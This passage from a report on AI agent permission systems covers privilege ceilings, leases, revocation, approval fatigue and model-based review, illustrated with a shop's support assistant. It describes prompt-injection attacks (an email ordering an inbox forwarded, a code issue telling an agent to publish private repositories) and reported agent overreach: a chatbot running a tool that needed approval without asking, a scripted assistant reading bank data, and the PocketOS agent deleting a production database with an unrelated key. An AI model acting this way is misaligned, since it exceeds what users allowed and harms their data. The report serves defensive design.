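If no plan fits, the system should check the request against the ceiling on access before asking an approver. Progent lets an organisation, a developer or a user write fixed rules by hand, and applies them before the rules for the task. If a fixed rule forbids a call, no later change to the task's policy can allow it.

A ceiling can also forbid combinations of access. Parkinson and colleagues label each piece of access with the dangerous properties it brings to a session, which can be untrusted input, sensitive data, or a channel that sends data out or changes something. Their ceiling forbids a session from having all three. A session keeps these properties after the access ends, and sub-agents inherit them. An agent can't get rid of them by requesting a new session, because only the issuer, the program that hands out credentials, can create one, and it does so when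 the owner starts a task.

The shop's chat already has two of the properties. If the shop counts other customers' records as sensitive data, the ceiling rules out access to the neighbour's complaint and to the whole billing database. A request limited to this customer's own charges can still go ahead.

Some legitimate work needs the forbidden combination. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a programmer who wants to move private code into a public repository. They would require either that the owner approve a one-time exception or that a trusted process clean the material and pass it to a separate session. A new session that read the private code again would have the same problem.

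### What a request should contain

An approver needs to know which task the request serves, exactly what data or operation it covers, and how long the access would last. The request should also list the access the agent already has, because a read that is harmless on its own can be dangerous when combined with other access. It should describe any narrower alternatives and whether the agent has tried them.

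These facts should come from the system. Parkinson and colleagues would build the explanation from the issuer's own records of the task, the access requested and the session's properties, because an injected instruction may control what the agent says. An agent following such an instruction might report that it needed the neighbour's complaint "to complete the refund". The session log would show that no refund rule refers to other customers' complaints, and that the request followed a message from the customer.

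The Model Context Protocol's draft specification already covers part of this. It describes how a client (the program that connects an agent to a tool server) can widen its access. If the client's token doesn't cover a call, the server should refuse it with an "insufficient scope" error and list the scopes the call needs. The client can then request the scopes on that list instead of relying on the model's guess. The server should list all the missing scopes at once, so that one operation doesn't lead to several requests.

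The server's reply doesn't include a purpose or a narrower alternative. Surapani and colleagues point out that no widely adopted vocabulary exists for stating the purpose a person has approved in a form that services can enforce. The shop can write "complaint about a double charge" on its own form, but the payments service can't interpret or enforce it.

The shop's system might fill in the assistant's three requests like this:

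| | Billing records | Refund | Neighbour's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Customer's complaint that the shop charged her twice on order 4417 | The same complaint | The same complaint |
| Exact access | Read the date, amount and status of card charges on order 4417 | Issue one £30 refund against the later charge | Read how the shop resolved one complaint in another customer's partition |
| Duration | 10 minutes | One use, within 20 minutes | One read |
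| Access already held | Help pages, her orders and her memory partition; the assistant can reply to her | The same, plus the two charges it has read | The same, plus the two charges it has read |
| Narrower alternatives | Order history: tried, shows no charges | Refund status: checked, no refund exists | Shared product notes: not tried |
| Ceiling | Allows it, since the data is her own | Allows it | Forbids it in this chat |

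The billing request now covers three facts about each charge on one order instead of a whole database. The approver can compare the two charges with the order before any money is refunded. The ceiling rules out the request for the neighbour's history. The form also shows that the assistant hasn't tried the product notes, which may explain how the shop handles double charges. If they don't, a member of staff can read the complaint and tell the assistant the remedy without sharing the neighbour's details.

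The system should keep the version of the request that the approver saw, so that later checks enforce the same limits. Several calls can then share one approval. For example, approving a refund can cover looking up the payment, creating the refund and sending a confirmation. Zhou and Zhang recommend grouping related operations like this, as long as each call stays within what the approver agreed to.

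### Progent's one-way rule

In Progent, a language model writes the first access policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent works. The system automatically applies changes that narrow the agent's access. It sends changes that expand access to an approver, which can be a person, a rule for each tool, or a setting that accepts or refuses all of them.

In the researchers' example, a user tells an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the policy lets the agent search only for that email. The email contains a request to summarise the user's recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model therefore proposes adding tools to read email, look up the Slack account and post a message. The solver classifies this as an expansion, which needs approval. After the agent looks up the account, the model proposes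 limiting posts to that account, and Progent makes this change without approval.

One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model ignores it, the policy stays the same. If the model is fooled and proposes adding the email-sending tool, the solver classifies this as another expansion, which the approver can refuse. Between approvals, the agent's set of permitted calls can shrink but not grow. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement.

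The Progent paper reports tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks while exposed to text planted to redirect it. With GPT-4o, now an old model, 39.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without a defence and 1.0 per cent with Progent. The agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. On another benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 4, Progent reduced the rate on AgentDojo from 6.8 to 0.5 per cent.

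These figures are weak evidence about approval, because the researchers had set Progent to accept every expansion. The improvement came from the policies the model wrote. A policy written from the user's request and never updated had already reduced the attack rate on AgentDojo to 2.5 per cent. Refusing all expansions gave the lowest attack rate of the automatic settings, and manual review brought it to zero. However, the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would always reject a malicious address, so zero is the rate a careful approver could achieve.

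Only 6 per cent of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, but approvers at a company with separate data sources would probably be busier than this suggests. The researchers had allowed from the start common read-only tools that they considered harmless, so the count probably leaves out many reads that such a company would want to approve.

Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. For example, if the agent is allowed to post a summary to Slack, injected text can change the summary's content. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that people could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

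### Meta's agents for users and owners of data

In Progent, a single system writes the policy and checks it. Meta's 2025 design for its data warehouse, the store of tables that its employees analyse, divides the work between two agents. A data-user agent helps an employee get data, and a data-owner agent helps the team responsible for a table decide who may read it.

Meta's data-user agent has three sub-agents. One suggests alternatives, such as an unrestricted table or a query that leaves out the restricted columns. Another offers a limited preview for low-risk exploration. The third drafts a permission request and negotiates with the data-owner agent, which follows the owning team's written procedure. Meta kept a person in the loop at the time but expected the agents to work more independently later.

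The system supplies much of the request. When a control blocks an employee's query, the warehouse records who tried to read what, and the agent can fetch that record. The employee can state her purpose by choosing a role for her current task. Otherwise, the system infers it from her recent activity. For example, if she was called at midnight to fix a failed data pipeline, the tables she opens next are probably related to the repair. Recent activity would be weaker evidence for an AI agent, since injected text might have caused it.

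For a preview, the data-user agent combines the employee's activity and profile with the form of her query, such as whether it takes an average or a random sample. The data-owner agent looks up descriptions of the table and its columns, and a language model produces a decision with reasons. Fixed rules then calculate the risk independently and check that the decision is consistent with it. Each employee also has a daily data budget based on how much she typically reads, which limits the loss if the agents make a mistake.

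Meta tested the system every day against past requests but gave no error rates. This measures agreement with earlier decisions, some of which may have granted too much access. The system served human employees, and Meta described requests from agents acting on their behalf as future work.

### Leases and budgets

New access should be temporary, however it was approved. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends granting sensitive access only when a task needs it and only for as long as the task lasts. Zhang and colleagues are stricter and would withdraw extra rights as soon as the agent has completed the action that needed them. Under the Model Context Protocol's procedure for widening access, by contrast, a client that needs more scopes should request a new token covering them and all the scopes it requested before. This prevents the client from losing permissions that other operations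 need, but no step in the procedure removes scopes the agent no longer needs.

A time limit alone isn't enough for the refund, because an agent could issue several in 20 minutes. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and delegates the job to two sub-agents, each with permission to buy one. Each stays within its limit, but the user gets two items. To prevent this, the system must check the remaining allowance and reserve it in a single step, before either sub-agent places an order.

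Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege in October 2026. Under this scheme, an agent starts with its baseline permissions and can acquire more within its envelope. Each extra permission is a lease, a grant that ends automatically after a set time. While a lease lasts, it draws on a budget that slowly refills. If the budget covers a request inside the envelope, the issuer grants it without consulting anyone.

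The cost per minute is

s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

with one term for each permission above the baseline. The weight w reflects the power of the operation: 1 to read, 3 to write, 9 to administer. The multiplier h starts at 1 and rises with each recent request in any of the agent's sessions, even a refused one, then gradually falls. The multiplier s reflects how close the session is to the ceiling. With one of the three forbidden properties it is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The ceiling refuses the third whatever the budget holds.

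The maximum lease length also depends on how powerful the access is. In the paper's example, an agent may hold read access for 60 minutes and write access for 20. The agent can give up a lease early, which stops the cost immediately, and it loses all its leases if the budget runs out. When a request falls inside the envelope but costs too much, the system refers it to the owner, who can approve extra credit for that access and task only.

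The agent can see the price of each option and of the access it holds but isn't using. This is meant to encourage it to choose weaker tools and return access it no longer needs. The issuer enforces the limits whether or not the agent pays attention to the prices. If an agent leases the same permission in task after task, the system can suggest that the owner add it to the baseline. It can also suggest removing permissions that the agent never uses.

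### A build fix and a burst of requests

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a coding assistant that works across 50 repositories, two public and 48 private. Its baseline lets it read the public repositories' issues, which count as untrusted input. Its envelope covers reading and changing code in all 50. The budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute.

At minute 40, the user asks the assistant to fix a failing build in a public repository. The assistant first requests read access to the code, at 1.5 units a minute, and finds the fault in six minutes. It then requests write access. Writing to a public repository is an outward channel, so s rises from 1.5 to 3 for everything the assistant holds, and h is about 1.22 for the new permission because of the earlier request. The rate becomes 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute. Six minutes later the assistant finishes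 the fix and gives up both permissions. It has used 9 units with read access alone and about 84 after gaining write access, for a total of about 93.

If the assistant had requested read and write access at the start and kept both for 20 minutes, it would have accumulated 12 units a minute, or 240 in total. Most of the reduction comes from giving the access back. An assistant that requested both permissions at once but returned them after the same 12 minutes would have accumulated 144 units.

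The attack begins at minute 90, in a new session, while the assistant is summarising issues on the other public repository. One issue contains an instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it, much as in the GitHub demonstration. From minute 92, the assistant requests read access to one private repository a minute. The session now has untrusted input and sensitive data, so s is 3, and h rises from 1.16 for the first request to 2.97 for the eighth. The total cost rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute.

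At minute 96, the assistant tries to open a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could read, on the public repository. That would add the outward channel, so the ceiling blocks it. At minute 100, the assistant tries to open a ninth private repository, but its remaining budget is too small. The system starts a single request to the owner and adds the next 21 repositories to it, so the owner sees an agent requesting access to 22 private repositories to summarise some issues. Just after minute 110, the budget runs out and the assistant loses access to all eight private repositories it had. At minute 125, it tries to publish again, and the ceiling blocks it because the session has held private data.

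These results come from a short simulation whose parameters Parkinson and colleagues chose to make the model's behaviour visible. The simulation shows how the rules work together, but not whether a real agent would use access sparingly. The experiments with privilege labels suggest that many models would do so only partly.

The example also shows how much protection depends on the ceiling. The budget let the assistant read eight private repositories and hold each for 11 to 18 minutes. If one of its tools had an unlabelled outward channel, such as a web address that could carry data, the assistant could have sent the code out within seconds. The prices wouldn't have helped much, because reading a secret file has the same weight as reading a harmless one, and the difference appears only through the session's properties. An attacker could also drain the budget to block legitimate work, or use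 the prices to find out which resources are sensitive.

### Taking access back

The shop may also want to end the assistant's access before a lease expires. How much this achieves depends on how far the work has gone. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, set out what the usual steps leave open:

| Step | What it establishes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
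| Cancelling the task | The service accepted or attempted the cancellation | Work under way, sub-tasks, messages already passed on |
| Ending the agent's process | That process has stopped | Remote tasks, scheduled jobs, queues, other credentials |
| Revoking its token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Credentials derived from it, cached permissions, requests already accepted |

If the assistant queues a refund with the payment service before the shop takes all three steps, the service can still pay it, because it has already accepted the refund. To prevent this, Zhu and Wang's method first stops the system from issuing new access under the old grant. It then puts a fence at each service that could still act on the grant, so that the service rejects anything that relies on it, and accounts for whatever got through earlier. If a service doesn't provide the evidence, the result is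 "indeterminate", and a time-out never counts as success.

Cutting off everything connected with the grant could stop legitimate work, although it would be simpler. If two customers' complaints share a sub-agent, withdrawing the permission for one shouldn't stop work on the other. Zhu and Wang let the sub-agent continue only after the system has explicitly moved it to a grant that is still valid on its own.

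The tests of the method covered 17 scripted cases and used no real outside services. Delayed operations still took effect when the program only cancelled the task or when it withdrew the grant without using fences. The simulated services rejected these operations when the program both withdrew the grant and used fences. The tests confirm that the program follows its rules, but not that payment companies or email providers would supply the fences it needs.

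Sometimes nobody knows whether an operation took place. If the refund request times out and the shop then revokes the permission, the assistant can't try again, but the customer may already have her money. Zhou and Zhang would keep the £30 reserved until the payments service confirms what happened. If a retry is still allowed, ordinary software sends it with the same identifier so the service can recognise a duplicate. But an agent may change its plan after a time-out and request two refunds of £15 instead, which the service would treat as new.

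Revoking access also can't recall a delivered email or erase what the agent has already read. Parkinson and colleagues assume the host discards a session's context, memory and caches when the session ends. Zhang and colleagues get a similar effect by creating a separate agent for each task and ending it afterwards. Their long-lived agent, which holds the user's profile, never deals directly with outside services.

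Anything saved to memory outlasts the session, so the shop has to control it through the labels on each record. Marking a record as revoked may not be enough. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five agent-memory systems a revoked policy and its replacement, and tested nine scenarios with nine models. None of the systems enforced the revocation by default. The old policy still came up in searches, ranked above the new one, and led agents to take the unsafe action. The researchers built a guard between the agent and its memory that withholds revoked records. Without one, the shop's assistant might retrieve its old permission to refund £100 without asking. The payments tool would still block the refund, but the assistant might already have promised it to the customer.

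## Who decides: people, standing rules or a model

Suppose the assistant asks to read the card charges on order 4417. The ceiling allows the request, but the shop still needs a way to decide whether to grant it. The system could ask a person each time, apply a rule written in advance, or have another model review the request.

A person can spot a senseless request that nobody foresaw, but she has to interrupt her work to review it and may not look closely. A standing rule takes up nobody's time and injected text can't change it, but it only covers the cases its author thought of. A reviewing model can interpret a case that no rule covers, and it doesn't get tired. It can also misjudge what the user wanted, and its reasons may be hard to check.

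In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The commercial agents tended to offer either frequent prompts or automatic review that users could barely see or control. In Anthropic's Claude chatbot, for example, a tool set to "Needs approval" sometimes ran without a prompt. The chatbot's stated reason was that the user's request implied permission. The companies may have changed their agents since the tests in May and June 2026. Only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

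### The user's consent and the owner's

The shop also has to work out whose decision it is. When the assistant requests access to the customer's own card charges, she is both the user and the person the data concerns. Her approval isn't enough for it to read the neighbour's complaint, because the complaint isn't hers to share.

Michael and Roesner argue that customer service agents serve many people with conflicting aims, so a malicious user could act through an agent if one user's wishes could determine its permissions. They cite a 2026 report by the security journalist Brian Krebs that hackers used Meta's support bot to take over Instagram accounts. Of the 21 systems they surveyed, only GuardAgent addresses malicious users in a setting with several users.

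A cross-partition read therefore needs two decisions. The user, or the employee who set the task, can confirm that the task needs the record, and the partition's owner decides whether this requester may have it. For the neighbour's complaint, the owner could be the neighbour or a staff member responsible for the shop's customer records. The neighbour isn't in the chat and might take days to reply, so the owner's decision will often be a standing rule, for instance that support staff may read past complaints but customers may read only their own. Meta's data-owner agent, which follows a team's written procedure, works similarly.

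Two approvers can also catch more mistakes than one. If each wrongly approved 40 per cent of unjustified requests and they judged independently, both would approve only 16 per cent. But they are unlikely to be fully independent, because both would read the same description of the request and each might assume the other had checked it.

### A simulated day with an assistant

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared the three ways of deciding in an experiment with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each participant supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for what the user had asked.

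The other seven went beyond the request, which Yan calls overreach. The assistant tried to phone the airport to confirm the flight, add $12 of travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, delete an old work timesheet, post publicly that the user was travelling, read the user's recent bank transactions, and read their private messages. The story had no attacker, and the assistant did this on its own initiative.

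One group of 34 participants approved or refused every action. For a second group of 44, Claude Sonnet 5 had reviewed the actions and cleared eight, so the participants decided on the other ten. The remaining 35 participants began by setting four standing rules, for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". Five routine actions, such as checking the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

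The participants who wrote rules had the weakest protection. After adjustment for the actions and their order, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided every action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let the assistant complete most of the required actions.

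The rules did little because 114 of the 140 were "ask", while 10 were "allow" and 16 were "never". An "ask" rule leaves the decision to a later prompt, and participants approved most of these prompts. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at the time and 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

The table shows how people responded to the overreach prompts they saw. The last row applies the overall approval rates to 20 unjustified requests at a gate like the shop's.

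| | Person decides every action | Model reviews first | User's standing rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All overreach prompts approved | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |
| Reading bank transactions approved | 12 of 34 (35.3%) | 18 of 44 (40.9%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) |
| Reading private messages approved | 12 of 34 (35.3%) | 19 of 44 (43.2%) | 17 of 23 (73.9%) |
| Approved out of 20 unjustified requests | 8 | 9 | 13 |

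The two reads of private data most closely resemble an agent's request for a new data source. Neither was related to the user's tasks, and no required action that day involved private data. A "never" rule would therefore have blocked both reads without interfering with any required action, but only 10 of the 35 rule-writers chose it. Another 23 chose "ask" and 2 chose "allow".

Participants also sometimes acted against their own earlier answers. Before the simulated day, they said how they would want an assistant to handle similar actions. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" was later asked to approve the matching action because their rule was "ask". They approved 24 of the 56 actions.

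The difference in approval rates doesn't show that writing rules made people more lenient. Participants with a "never" rule for private data didn't see the two read requests, so only people who had chosen a less strict rule were asked. Across all 35 rule-writers, the assistant read the bank transactions of 17 (49 per cent) and the private messages of 19 (54 per cent). Both shares are still above the 35 per cent in the group that decided every action, so leaving out people with a "never" rule doesn't explain the whole gap. But the three designs differed in several ways, and Yan did not collect people's reasons for approving. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, although the pattern was similar without them.

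Even the lowest of these rates is a problem for the shop. If approvers let through 8 of every 20 unjustified requests, a customer who keeps prompting the assistant to make them will soon get one approved. The shop's own rates could be better or worse, since the participants were paid $10 to supervise a simulation and had no real money or messages at stake.

In this test, the model flagged all seven overreach actions, and the 46.1 per cent got through because people approved them. Treating every flag as a refusal would have blocked all seven, but also three of the 11 required actions. The test used one fixed set of decisions about 18 actions, so it is weak evidence of how reliable such reviews are in general.

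Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so the shop can't treat its approvers' confidence as evidence that the gate works. The rule-writers saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but setting rules did not reliably save time. They spent 129 seconds on decisions, including the time to set the rules, compared with 142.

Standing rules also need a way to match each tool to the right rule. Yan fixed the matches in advance for the experiment, but separately tested a model that classified real tools from their descriptions. Under a simulated "never" rule, the model failed to block 14 per cent of the tools the rule should have covered and wrongly blocked 4 per cent of the others.

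### Approval fatigue

People who see many prompts tend to stop reading them, which security researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a page by the vendor, reports that users of its coding agent accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. This is the figure most often quoted for approval fatigue, and Parkinson and colleagues cite it. The page doesn't give the number of prompts or the period they cover. The feature it describes first appeared on 24 March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). By August, Anthropic was reporting 97 per cent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

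Anthropic also ran an experiment to measure how many harmful requests people miss, which neither figure shows. It hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study, and in each session replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. People caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

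This result is much worse than in Yan's experiment, where people refused more than half of the overreach when they decided every action. Anthropic's testers saw many more actions than the 18 in Yan's experiment, and saw them as commands rather than in plain language. They also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result while explaining why it was replacing human approval with its own automated review. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to these factors, since the early and late prompts came from the same set-up.

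In the shop's earlier calculation, a decision cost £1 and a wrongful disclosure £10,000. An approver who catches 13.6 per cent of harmful requests is worth the cost if more than one request in 1,360 is harmful. If the approver catches only 5 per cent, the threshold rises to one in 500. Approval can therefore be worth the cost even when approvers are inattentive, but at a 5 per cent catch rate it would let through 19 of every 20 harmful requests.

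Software practitioners describe similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Among those 107 respondents, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so people are probably less careful than they say. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent to work faster.

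About three quarters of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely. While 98.1 per cent were more willing to grant read-only access, 61.7 per cent would never give an agent sensitive data. A cross-partition read is both read-only and sensitive. An approver who sees only "read memory" in the prompt may treat the request as safe, so the prompt has to name whose records the agent would read.

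Fatigue also leads people to turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from wiped drives to leaked passwords. Human review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information to judge. Some reports involved both. People tend to post about disasters and not about the prompts that prevented one, so the reports show ways that review fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

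### Review by another model

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by having a model review actions in the user's place. In auto mode, a fast first check flags anything doubtful, and a second check reasons about the flagged actions before deciding whether to block them. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the reviewer, and the tool results because injected text usually arrives in them. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user.

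In Anthropic's tests, this process wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic calls the 17 per cent figure "the honest number", though 52 cases is a small sample.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent overwrites the project's history to do it. The reviewer approves this because the request sounds like permission, without checking whether it covers something that drastic. A reviewer could make the same mistake with the shop's assistant if the customer writes "do whatever you need to sort this out", and treat this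 as consent to read her neighbour's complaint.

According to Yan, automated permission systems also missed some escalations in AmPermBench, a stress test of auto mode, when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous. Apollo Research, a safety company that Anthropic worked with, wrote attacks designed to get past the reviewer. After Anthropic used some of these attacks to strengthen the reviewer, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

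Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that it had allowed. This is a strong case for using auto mode instead of a tired approver, at least for obviously dangerous commands. But Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with it where the stakes are high.

Auto mode is also a poor guide to reviewing reads, because Anthropic built it mainly to prevent destructive actions and keep data from leaving the user's systems. In the version Anthropic describes, the reviewer checks calls to external tools but not file reads or searches, since those don't change anything. If the shop used a similar reviewer and kept the assistant's memory in ordinary files, the assistant could open the neighbour's partition without review.

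### Approvals that cover later requests

A system can leave decisions to a person but ask her less often by reusing her answers. Many agents already offer an "Always allow" button, but it usually approves a whole tool. Someone who clicks it to let an agent search a project folder also lets it search her home directory, because both searches use the same tool.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, which sets limits on each approval for agents that use the Model Context Protocol. It describes every call by where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the call does to it. A new call goes ahead without a prompt only if it stays within an approved boundary on all four. Otherwise ConLeash asks again and offers a few choices of different breadth, such as this file, this folder or the folder above it.

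In the shop, an employee might allow the assistant to read card charges on this customer's orders for use in this chat. The assistant could then look at another of her orders without asking. It would have to ask again before reading the neighbour's charges, because they come from a different source, or before emailing the customer's charges to an outside address, because that sends them somewhere new. Users can also write fixed prohibitions in plain language, which ConLeash turns into rules that no later approval can override.

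Li and colleagues tested ConLeash with 16 agent users, 13 of whom admitted clicking "Always allow" just to stop the prompts. Each did some tasks with ConLeash and some with ordinary tool-wide approvals. Lasting approvals with limits made up 46.3 per cent of their decisions with ConLeash, while 13.3 per cent of their decisions with the ordinary system were lasting approvals, all without limits. ConLeash let 41.9 per cent of tool calls through under an earlier approval, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it. It also correctly enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions they wrote, but couldn't interpret vague ones such as "don't touch my photos".

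This shows that people will use narrower approvals if the system offers them, but not that they refuse more of the requests they should refuse. The sample was also small, with 16 people recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn. A careless approval does more harm when the system reuses it, although the limits on the approval contain the damage.

Li and colleagues then replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, containing 1,435 tool calls. In 291 of these calls, the agent went beyond what the developer had approved. ConLeash caught 278 of them and auto mode caught 6. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another, and auto mode allowed the deletion as an ordinary local file operation. The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers labelled the sessions using its own definition of a boundary. As they acknowledge, auto mode checks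 for actions that are dangerous in themselves and doesn't track what the user has approved.

ConLeash uses a language model to describe each call, which took 4.69 seconds on average. Comparing the result with earlier approvals took 8.2 milliseconds. If the model describes a sensitive record as harmless, the decision will be wrong even though the comparison is correct. The shop could avoid much of this delay and risk of error by using the labels it already keeps on memory records.

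### Predicting what the user would say

A system can also predict how a user would answer a request she has never seen. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which of their data an imaginary assistant could share in situations involving health, finance, entertainment and other topics. Participants tended to answer fairly consistently within each kind of situation, and their answers often resembled those of other participants. The researchers therefore built a model that predicts a person's decisions from her own earlier answers and those of similar users.

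The model was right 85.1 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was 66.9 per cent without any of the person's earlier answers, and answers from one to four earlier queries improved it by 10.8 per cent. Accuracy rose to 94.4 per cent when the model made only its most confident predictions, but this left other requests undecided.

At 85.1 per cent accuracy, about 3 predictions in every 20 are wrong. A wrong refusal means an unnecessary prompt or a failed task, while a wrong approval discloses data, and the user may never find out. Wu and colleagues report that 92.8 per cent of the model's positive predictions were correct (its precision). If a positive prediction means sharing the data, about 7 in every 100 automatic disclosures would go against the user's wishes. The shop could reduce the harm by letting the model approve only data that would do little damage if it were disclosed.

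The bigger problem is that the model learns to give the answer the user would have given, so if she approves requests out of fatigue, even a perfect prediction will repeat her mistake. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. Yan's participants approved 24 actions of a kind they had earlier said they never wanted, and a model trained on those approvals would learn to allow such actions. Predicting the customer's preferences also doesn't help with the neighbour's complaint, because releasing it isn't the customer's decision.

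### Clearer prompts and fewer of them

Some mistakes happen because the prompt doesn't tell people what they are approving. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`. It looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. They suggest that the system show which files a command read or changed. The shop can do something similar by replacing "run query on memory store" with "read another customer's complaint from last month".

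The system can show a command's actual effects only after running it. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files. The agent can inspect the effects of each command and undo its mistakes, and the user reviews the remaining changes in one batch at the end. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other 3, the changes stayed separate from the real files until the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions for the user. The test harness in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) also undoes commands that an approver blocks, and it gives the agent the reason.

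A single review at the end may leave people too little control over a long task. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm at points along the way. People can also approve a plan before the work starts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that people read plans before answering, but it doesn't prove that they are better at spotting danger in a plan, because they may reject one when they want a different approach to the task.

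The shop can batch approvals at the end for refund drafts or file changes, which it can hold back until someone has looked at them. Reads need approval beforehand, so YoloFS requests it before the agent opens a sensitive file, whichever command the agent uses. The shop can still group several reads into one request, such as all the records the assistant needs for the kettle complaint, as long as the right person approves the request before the assistant opens the first record.

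## Checking that the limits hold

Once the right person approves the assistant's request to read the card charges on order 4417, the shop's system has to turn her approval into credentials and checks. These may allow more than she approved, and nobody will notice as long as the assistant reads only those charges. The shop therefore has to test what the assistant can do as well as check what it did.

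### Comparing the policy with its implementation

Zhou and Zhang state the test as a formula. Let P be the approved policy and M(P) the credentials and enforcement rules that implement it. E(M(P)) is the set of effects those controls allow, such as a particular email reaching a particular person. The function α translates these effects into the terms the policy uses, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. The implementation preserves the policy's limits if

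α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

In words, everything the implementation allows must lie inside the approved policy.

Their example of the email to Alice fails this test. The user allowed one summary to go to Alice, so ⟦P⟧ contains a single delivery, but the system issued a credential with general permission to send mail. Suppose there are only two documents and two possible recipients, Alice and Bob. The credential then allows four deliveries, three of them outside the policy. The implementation fails even if the agent never writes to Bob. The shop could fix this by having the mail service check the recipient and content, or by checking each message before it reaches the service.

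An implementation that refused to send anything would pass, so the shop also has to check that permitted work goes through. The formula also assumes the policy is correct. If the user meant Alice in accounts but the policy names Alice in sales, an implementation that enforces the policy perfectly will still send the summary to the wrong person.

Software can check the formula automatically if three conditions hold. The policy and the tools' effects must be written in a logical language restricted enough that a program can always reach an answer. The translation α must err towards including too much, so that a search that might return two customers' records counts as reading both. And the agent must be unable to bypass the controls. A company whose tools call outside services will struggle to meet these conditions, because it can't inspect everything those services do. If it can't meet them,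 it has to test a sample of the possible effects instead.

Some limits apply to a series of actions. If the assistant may refund up to £20 at a time and £100 a day, six £20 refunds in one day satisfy the first limit but break the second. For such limits, the sets in the formula have to contain whole sequences of actions. Surapani and colleagues call limits on combined effects "aggregation bounds" and list them among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

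### Testing before launch

The shop can begin by comparing the access the assistant's policy allows (its declared authority) with the access the assistant actually has (its effective authority). A tester takes each credential the assistant's tools use and tries operations just outside the policy, such as opening another customer's order or issuing a larger refund than the policy permits. She does this without the model, because a model that follows the policy might never try them. Some attempts may succeed, so she should work on a copy of the system with invented data.

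She should also look for credentials that nobody meant the agent to have. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles* describes an April 2026 incident at the company PocketOS. A coding agent working in a test environment hit a credential error, found an access key unrelated to its task, and used it to delete the company's production database and backups in nine seconds. A list of the agent's tools would not have included that key.

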